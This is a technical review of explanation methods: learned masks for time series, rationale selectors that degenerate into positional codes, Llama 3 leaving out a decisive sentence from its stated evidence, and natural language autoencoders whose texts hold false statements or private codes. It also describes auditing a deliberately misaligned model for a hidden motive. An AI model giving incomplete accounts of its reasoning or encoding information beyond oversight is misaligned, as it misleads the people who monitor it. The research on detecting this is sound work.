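*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, by Zheng, Liu and colleagues, extends TimeX++ and reports the same accuracy for its masks. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking of cells. The last two columns show results for three of the datasets when Liu, Wang and colleagues left out one term of the objective.

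| Dataset | TimeX++ | Best rival | No label consistency | No reference penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.891 | 0.832 (TimeX) | 0.225 | 0.194 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.847 | 0.712 (TimeX) | – | – |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.759 | 0.688 (TimeX) | 0.095 | 0.069 |
| LowVar | 0.947 | 0.869 (Integrated Gradients) | – | – |
| ECG | 0.660 | 0.472 (TimeX) | 0.621 | 0.152 |

TimeX++ had the best AUPRC on all five datasets, four of which are artificial, but TimeX had higher precision on SeqComb-UV (0.941 against 0.907) and higher recall on LowVar (0.900 against 0.833). When the explained model was a convolutional network, Integrated Gradients had a higher AUPRC than TimeX++ on FreqShapes (0.991 against 0.913). Neither paper compares TimeX++ with Extrmask or ContraLSP, so it is unclear which way of restricting a learned filler works best.

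The last column is the best sign that the generator leaks information without the reference penalty. It can then reproduce the right prediction whatever the mask marks, so training does not push the mask to be accurate. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse only to the missing reference. Removing the distribution penalty did much less damage, with an AUPRC of 0.642 on the heart recordings (ECG).

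The other ablation removes label consistency, the only part of the objective that involves the explained model. The method's AUPRC on ECG was still 0.621, well above every rival's. The ground truth for this dataset is the QRS interval, the sharp spike in each heartbeat, and a network can apparently find these spikes without any reference to the explained model. A high score on ECG is therefore weak evidence that the mask explains what the model used.

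### Changing only the marked cells

The extended TimeX++ also produces counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the model to predict another class. For these, the generator outputs a change E, and the altered series is

X̃ = X + M · E

Multiplying E by M, a mask of zeros and ones, guarantees that every unmarked cell keeps its original value after training. During training, the method also uses a noise term, based on a real series from the target class, which can change unmarked cells. A further penalty, the bound, adds up the squared changes outside the mask. Zheng and colleagues call it a "hard causal anchor", but it is a soft penalty. The bound acts only on the noise term, which the method drops after training, because M · E is already zero outside the mask.

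The bound sets no limit inside the mask, so the generator can concentrate a large signal there. The results for the heart recordings suggest that it does. The table compares TimeX++ with four other counterfactual methods, each of which had to change the prediction to a given class. The last column shows the approximate size of a change where one occurs, calculated by dividing the average change per cell by the share of cells changed.

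| Method | Reached the target class (%) | Confidence in the target class (%) | Cells changed (%) | Average change per cell | Change per changed cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 100.0 | 93.6 | 100.0 | 0.275 | 0.28 |
| AB-CF | 100.0 | 84.1 | 70.1 | 0.189 | 0.27 |
| M-CELS | 23.1 | 24.2 | 2.2 | 0.013 | 0.59 |
| CONFETTI | 97.7 | 50.5 | 28.7 | 0.080 | 0.28 |
| TimeX++ | 84.8 | 84.7 | 8.4 | 0.251 | 3.0 |

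TimeX++ changed far fewer cells than the three methods that nearly always reached the target, but it changed each one about ten times as much. It also failed to reach 15% of the targets. Of those other three methods, CONFETTI made the smallest overall change, but the model had only low confidence in the target afterward.

On SeqComb-UV, CONFETTI reached the target class about as often as TimeX++ (89.4% and 89.0%) but changed 21% of the cells, compared with 52% for TimeX++. When any other class was acceptable, TimeX++ succeeded every time on all four artificial datasets, but it changed 62% of the cells on SeqComb-UV, three times as many as CONFETTI.

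Large changes in a few cells may reflect a real difference between classes, or they may be spikes that no real series contains. To test whether the counterfactuals depend on fine adversarial patterns, Zheng and colleagues added random noise to half of the time steps. On two artificial datasets, more than 80% of the counterfactuals still reached the target class. This is evidence that they don't depend on such patterns, but large spikes would survive the noise too.

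### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is part of the formula and holds regardless of how training goes, while a soft constraint is only a penalty in the objective. Training will violate the soft constraint whenever doing so improves another term by more than the added penalty.

| Constraint | Type | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A fully kept cell shows its original value (Extrmask, ContraLSP) | Hard | The filler can depend on the removed values |
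| The explained model stays fixed (all three methods) | Hard | Adversarial patterns, and signals that a generator translates |
| Unmarked cells stay the same (TimeX++ counterfactuals) | Hard | Changes of any size inside the mask |
| Small fillers (Extrmask, ContraLSP) | Soft | Small values where the model is sensitive |
| Fillers unlike their own cluster (ContraLSP) | Soft | Fillers that reveal the class in reverse |
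| Realistic distribution (TimeX++) | Soft | A copy of the input |
| Closeness to a noise-filled reference (TimeX++ attribution) | Soft | Small changes spread over many cells |

None of the hard constraints in the table prevents a network from using removed values to generate the filler. Even if the generator received only the kept values, the mask could pass it information about the removed ones, because the mask network takes the whole series as input.

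Neither the ContraLSP paper nor the two TimeX++ papers tests for leakage directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues credit the stability of their results to the absence of label leakage, but they infer that absence from their method's design. Later, *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) suggests adding label consistency and realistic perturbations to learned masks for intensive-care models. *CoLaX* (2026) describes TimeX++ as explicitly mitigating trivial solutions.

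A direct test for leakage would be to replace the removed values with those of another series, keep the mask and the kept values fixed, and run the generator again. If the model's prediction changes, the generated part carries information about the removed values. The test needs no retraining, but the replacement values should fit the kept ones, since otherwise the generator's output may change because the input is unlike its training data.

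### Three aims that conflict

These methods are designed to produce fillers that are uninformative, realistic and close to the original, but a filler can't fully achieve all three. For example, two neighbouring readings might be normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. The mask always keeps the first reading, and the filler replaces the second.

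| Filler | Depends on the removed value | Realistic pair | Average squared distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average, 0 | No | No | 1.00 |
| The reading from another record | No | No | 2.00 |
| The best guess from the kept reading | No | No, too regular | 0.19 |
| A random draw given the kept reading | No | Yes | 0.38 |
| A copy of the removed reading | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The random draw is realistic and, given the kept value, independent of the removed one. Its average squared distance from the original can't fall below 0.38 without giving up one of those properties. The best possible guess made without the removed value has an average squared error of 0.19, so any filler closer to the original than that must have used the removed value. A penalty that pulls the filler's average squared distance below 0.19 directly rewards leakage.

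Liu, Zhang and colleagues want fillers to be uninformative in a stronger sense, with no support for the original class. This also conflicts with realism, because if the kept part of a heart recording shows an irregular rhythm, a realistic filler will often continue it. The prediction then stays the same with only a few beats marked. That is correct if the question is whether those beats are enough, but it hides how much the other beats contributed.

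Their measurements show this conflict. On two artificial datasets, Extrmask's fillers were the most realistic, with divergences from the real data of 0.022 and 0.010, compared with 0.039 on both for ContraLSP's fillers and 0.052 and 0.042 for zeros. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Extrmask's network producing fillers from the current series alone, which is also why the fillers aren't guaranteed to be uninformative.

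## When the explanation consists of words

A text classifier's explanation can be a few words taken from the text. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) call such extracts rationales. They trained a selector to produce the rationale jointly with a predictor that receives only the rationale. L2X later applied the same kind of joint training to other data.

Training minimises the predictor's error plus two penalties:

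λ₁ · (number of words kept) + λ₂ · (number of boundaries between kept and dropped words)

The second penalty favours phrases over scattered words. Nobody tells the selector which words are right.

Lei and colleagues tested the design on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. In 994 reviews, annotators had marked which aspect each sentence was about. When the selector kept 14% of the words to explain the appearance rating, 96.3% of them came from sentences about appearance. Selecting words by attention weight reached 80.6%. The test is coarse because even a comma from the right sentence counts as correct.

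### Degenerate rationales

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* that such a selector can fail by keeping only the first word of every negative text and only the last word of every positive one. The predictor would then be right every time, whatever the words were. They call this degeneration. Jethani and colleagues later proved that this kind of one-feature code is optimal.

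They also looked for degeneration in a trained model. They used short passages about a beer's appearance and penalised rationales that had more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words. The selector then tended to pick colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most of these passages begin with the colour, so the selector could have used some colours to signal a good rating and others to signal a bad one. This suggests degeneration but doesn't prove it, because colour may affect how much a reviewer likes the look of a beer. Predictions from the rationales were also less accurate than those from the full text (76.4% compared with 82.3%).

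A second selector, which received a predicted label along with the text, provides clearer evidence. Yu and colleagues expected the label to improve accuracy, and with 10% of the words kept, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%. But the share of kept words that came from the right sentences fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. For one negative review, the rationale consisted of a full stop, "looks" and two instances of "no". It left out "pretty gross" and "swamp water".

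### A predictor for the words left out

Complement control, the remedy that Yu and colleagues propose, adds a third network, which predicts the label from the words that the selector left out. If L_p is the main predictor's loss and L_c is the third network's loss, the selector receives the penalty

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

The penalty is zero only if the left-out words predict the label worse than the kept ones by at least the margin h. A selector that signals a bad review with a full stop leaves "pretty gross" in the remainder, where the third network can use it to predict the label. The selector can avoid the penalty by moving that phrase into the rationale. The third network can detect where words are missing, so it too could learn a code based on their positions.

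The table shows percentage accuracy on the beer passages and on a 19-class task in which the model classifies the relation between two things in a sentence. A predictor given the full text reached 87.1% on the beer passages and 77.8% on the relation task.

| Selector | Beer, kept words | Beer, left-out words | Relations, kept words | Relations, left-out words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
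| Original design with complement control | 82.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 30.9 |
| Given the predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
| Given the predicted label, with complement control | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 29.1 |

The selector that received the label kept about eight words per beer passage, and these predicted the rating as well as the full text. The left-out words predicted it almost as well, so most of the evidence was still outside the rationale. Complement control moved some of that evidence into the rationale, though the left-out words still predicted the rating much better than guessing. For the original design, complement control changed little on the beer passages.

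Two people who saw only the left-out words guessed the rating correctly 63.5% of the time with the original design and 58.0% with complement control and the predicted label. They didn't know any code that the selector and predictor might share, so their accuracy is a fair check of how much readable evidence the selector left out.

Under complement control, the selector can still leave out a switch input. Yu and colleagues prove that a selection is optimal if it is short, predicts the label as well as the full text does, and leaves the remainder less informative by the margin h. The encoding explanation in the three-coin example of Puli and colleagues meets these conditions for any h up to 0.37 nats. As in the ROAR test, the left-out coins contain no information about the label, so the third network can do no better than chance, and the selection still omits the switch coin.

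Repeated evidence conflicts with the length limit. If a verdict appears three times in a review, the selector has to keep all three statements. In a question-matching task with many informative words, the left-out words remained almost as useful as the kept ones, even with complement control.

### Rationale models since 2025

The problem persists in newer models. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that its own rationale network degenerated in most cases, usually into a code based on position. The paper's remedy is to discard versions of the network whose selections fall in clearly different parts of the document for different classes. This can catch a code that uses the first sentence, but not one that uses colours.

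According to *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), degeneration is more severe with pretrained language models such as BERT. These models represent the words of a sentence so similarly that the selector struggles to pick out the relevant ones, while the predictor is powerful enough to learn from the wrong ones.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that fit this account. For beer appearance, with about 10% of the text selected, the standard design's F1 score against the words annotators had marked was 48.8 with small recurrent networks and 20.0 with BERT. The BERT figure comes from another group's experiment.

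Liu, Niu and colleagues argue that a selector can create a link between a word and the label even if the original data contain none. Suppose full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the selector selects them mainly from positive ones. In the selected text, a full stop then indicates a positive review.

Liu, Niu and colleagues trained a selector to keep 10% of each text without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, close to the accuracy of a predictor trained on the full texts. The full-text predictor was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the predictor trained on them had learned irrelevant patterns.

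This shows that high training accuracy is poor evidence for a rationale, but a code isn't the only possible cause. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised the training fragments. The 58% probably underestimates the sentiment in the fragments, because the full-text predictor had never trained on fragments. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a predictor trained on a random 10% of each review was right 65.7% of the time.

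*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* also addresses this with a third network, called the attacker. It selects words from the same text that make the predictor output the wrong class. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker selects a full stop from a negative review. The predictor must then learn to give both classes equal probability whenever it receives the attacker's selection, which makes the full stop useless as a signal.

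The attacker sometimes selects real evidence, such as a compliment in a negative review. The predictor can still learn that compliments are positive, because they are more common in positive reviews. Even if they were equally common in both, half the training targets for a compliment would be 1 and half would be 0.5, for an average of 0.75.

With about 10% of the words kept, the attacker raised the F1 score from 48.8 to 57.8 for appearance, from 63.7 to 66.6 for aroma and from 58.7 to 62.0 for palate. It changed the predicted class only about half the time, close to chance, but did so far more often against the standard design. Each text result comes from a single random seed. The supporting theory covers only patterns unrelated to the label in the original data, so it doesn't cover encoding by switch, in which the selected words are real evidence.

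*Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) drops the requirement that the selected words predict the label. It instead selects the parts of the input that the network's weights can use, so training no longer directly rewards the selector for using a code that the predictor can decode.

### The sentence that Llama 3 left out

Puli and colleagues found encoding in an explanation that involved no selector training. They wrote film reviews from the template "My day was … and the movie was …", with an adjective in each gap. A second sentence either ended the review or contained an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked Meta's language model Llama 3 to classify the sentiment about the film and list the words that mattered. In the prompt, they told the model to include every word on which it had based its selection.

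When a review described a day as "resplendent" and a film as "hollow", Llama 3 listed only "hollow" in its explanation. When the last sentence reversed the adjectives, it listed only "resplendent". On more than 70% of the data, it named the adjective that described the film but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective did. Llama 3 must have used that sentence, which is a switch input, to pick the right word.

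The explanations scored −2.78 on STRIPE-X, the test that penalises information in the selection. Any score below −0.69 indicates encoding here. The penalty weight was 20, which is large, but any weight above about 5 would also have put the score below −0.69, because the other part of the score is an average log-probability and cannot be above zero.

The experiment covers one model, one prompt and one template. Llama 3 may also have interpreted the request as many people would, as asking which word shows that the film was bad, and "hollow" is a natural answer to that. But anyone who reads only that answer would wrongly conclude that the last sentence had no effect.

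Llama 3 could list only words from the review. Puli and colleagues point out that a free-text explanation, which has no such limit, can also encode a prediction, and they leave detecting such cases to future work.

### Translating activations into text and back

Researchers also use free text to explain the internal state of language models. At each word, a layer of such a model produces an activation, which is a long list of numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two further networks, both starting as copies of the explained model. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

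‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

while the explained model stays fixed. This is joint training, with the verbalizer in the role of the selector and the reconstructor in the role of the predictor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this objective does not require the text to be readable or related to the activation's content. They keep it readable by first training both networks on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and by adding a penalty during the main training. The finished autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

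The texts helped an automated auditor find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. In this test by Anthropic, which developed the method, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the texts and less than 3% without them. In another test, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in an explanation, changed related words, and used the reconstructor to compute the matching change in the activation. When they applied this change, the model being explained ended its rhyme as intended about half the time. That would be unlikely if "rabbit" were an arbitrary symbol used only by the two networks.

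However, many individual statements are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites Anthropic's figures for the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder, which show that 64% of its statements about themes were correct, compared with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the texts for their themes and confirming any finding by independent methods.

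### Why a good reconstruction can contain false statements

Suppose a text is about a historical dynasty, and its explanation names the right dynasty but the wrong king. If the reconstructor uses the dynasty and ignores the king, the mistake doesn't affect the score, so training never corrects it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the score compares the reconstruction with only one activation, so training never requires the explanation to rule out others. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likewise argues that a successful reconstruction proves only that the explanation contains enough information to recreate the activation.

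*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measures how much the reconstruction depends on each statement. Its audit replaces one statement with a false alternative and records the drop in a reconstruction score, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A statement is "grounded" if the drop exceeds a threshold.

Dingeto audited 1,517 specific statements from a published autoencoder for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B model. The average reconstruction score was 0.84, but only about 2% of the statements were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The audit is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Paraphrasing the explanations lowered the score only to 0.75, while masking their content words lowered it to 0.04. The reconstructor therefore relied on the explanations' general meaning, and their exact wording is unlikely to contain a code here.

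Codes did appear in a second experiment, where Dingeto knew exactly what each activation could contain. A small language model processed stories generated from a template, and an autoencoder generated an explanation of the model's activation partway through each story. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. In the explanation, she was at a market with a mirror, and the score was 0.94.

| Word in the explanation | Word in the story | Drop in score if changed |
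|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstructor depended on three false words and hardly used the only true one. It depended most on "paint", which describes something that happens only after the point where the activation was recorded. The activation couldn't have contained that information, so the word must have had another function between the two networks.

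Such codes developed in all five runs with standard training. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto gave the same texts to an independent reconstructor that had never trained on this verbalizer's output. The share of grounded words in the affected positions fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true words that had been grounded stayed grounded. EVAL-X uses the same idea to score a selector, with a predictor that has never trained on the selector's masks.

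*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested whether a good score requires true statements. The researchers replaced the initial summaries with deliberately false ones, then trained an autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B as usual. The autoencoder recovered 68% of the variance, even though a language model judged 99.3% of its statements implausible. A control that started from ordinary summaries recovered 70%, and even there, training reduced the share of plausible statements from 21% to 7.6%.

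One possible reason is that both autoencoders usually quoted the last word of the input correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that word, recovered 67% of the variance. The false statements might also be a code, varying with the input in a pattern that the reconstructor learned to use.

Training does remove useless text. The experimenters added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial summary, and it disappeared within 100 training steps. The explanations were limited to 150 tokens (words or parts of words), so a sentence that never varied only took up space. Like the sparsity penalty on a mask, the length limit favours whatever helps the second network, whether or not it is true.

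### Where the comparison with masks ends

Text has far more room for a code than a mask does. A mask that selects 15 words from a 150-word review can carry about 67 bits, while a 150-token text drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to about 2,300 bits. Readable English uses only a fraction of that capacity, but 20 choices between two synonyms would add 20 bits without changing the meaning.

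Words in a free-text explanation also don't have to match any position in the input. A mask can mislead by what it selects, but each word it keeps does appear in the review, at the position the mask shows. The word "market" in the story about Mia appears nowhere in the input. In this respect, the explanation resembles a time series made entirely of fillers, written by a network that had access to everything.

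For the same reason, the definition of encoding doesn't apply directly. It compares inputs that have the same values for the selected features, and a sentence written by a verbalizer is not the value of any feature. That leaves testing each statement. A reader can check a statement about the input against the original text, but has no equivalent text for checking a statement about what the model was "thinking".

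### Changing the score or changing the model

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps the autoencoder but changes its score. Its method, Flow-NLA, models the whole distribution of activations that fit an explanation and rewards the verbalizer when the actual activation is likely under that distribution. For example, one explanation might fit the values −1 and 1 equally well, while another fits a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with the same expected squared error, so the usual score cannot distinguish the two explanations, but a likelihood can. On three model families, the method slowed the growth of false statements during training without making the texts less useful.

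In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false statements in the generated texts with extensions such as using activations from several layers and positions. They also tested whether the texts reveal hidden knowledge, the influence of a misleading hint, or an undisclosed fabrication. Every measure improved early in training, but some worsened with longer training.

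Dingeto found that rewarding the verbalizer for grounded statements led it to restructure its sentences without grounding more of them. Choosing the best of five explanations with a separate judge reduced the share of false statements only from 74.7% to 68.8%. Dingeto therefore changed the explained model itself, with a method called RECAP. During the model's training, small linear classifiers try to read chosen facts from its activations, and their loss is added to the usual one:

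language-modelling loss + w · classifier loss

The model learns to store those facts in a form that a simple classifier can read. Dingeto measured the result with newly trained classifiers, called probes, because the original classifiers could have adapted to the model.

On the template stories, probes recovered the chosen facts perfectly, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. Explanations from new autoencoders for these models almost always contained the correct facts, without codes. The explanation of Mia's story now included the forest and the compass, and changing either word lowered the score by about 0.3.

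The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, where the chosen facts were whether certain words had appeared recently. About 45% of the words in the explanations were correct, compared with 6% without RECAP. More words were grounded than true, so the explanations still contained false wording that was useful to the reconstructor.

The probes were more reliable than the text. They ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. Dingeto then simulated an adversary who replaces a true word with the false one that least harms the reconstruction score. This avoided about 87% of the score drop that a random false word would cause, but the probes still had an AUROC of 0.952. Without RECAP, their AUROC fell to 0.508, about the same as guessing.

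This protection covers only the facts that the developer chose in advance. For other words, probes did no better with RECAP than without it. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers, and RECAP cannot be added to a finished model without changing its weights. The probes also show only what an activation stores. When Dingeto altered the stored facts directly, the model's behaviour hardly changed, so a statement can be true of the activation and still explain little about why the model gave its answer.
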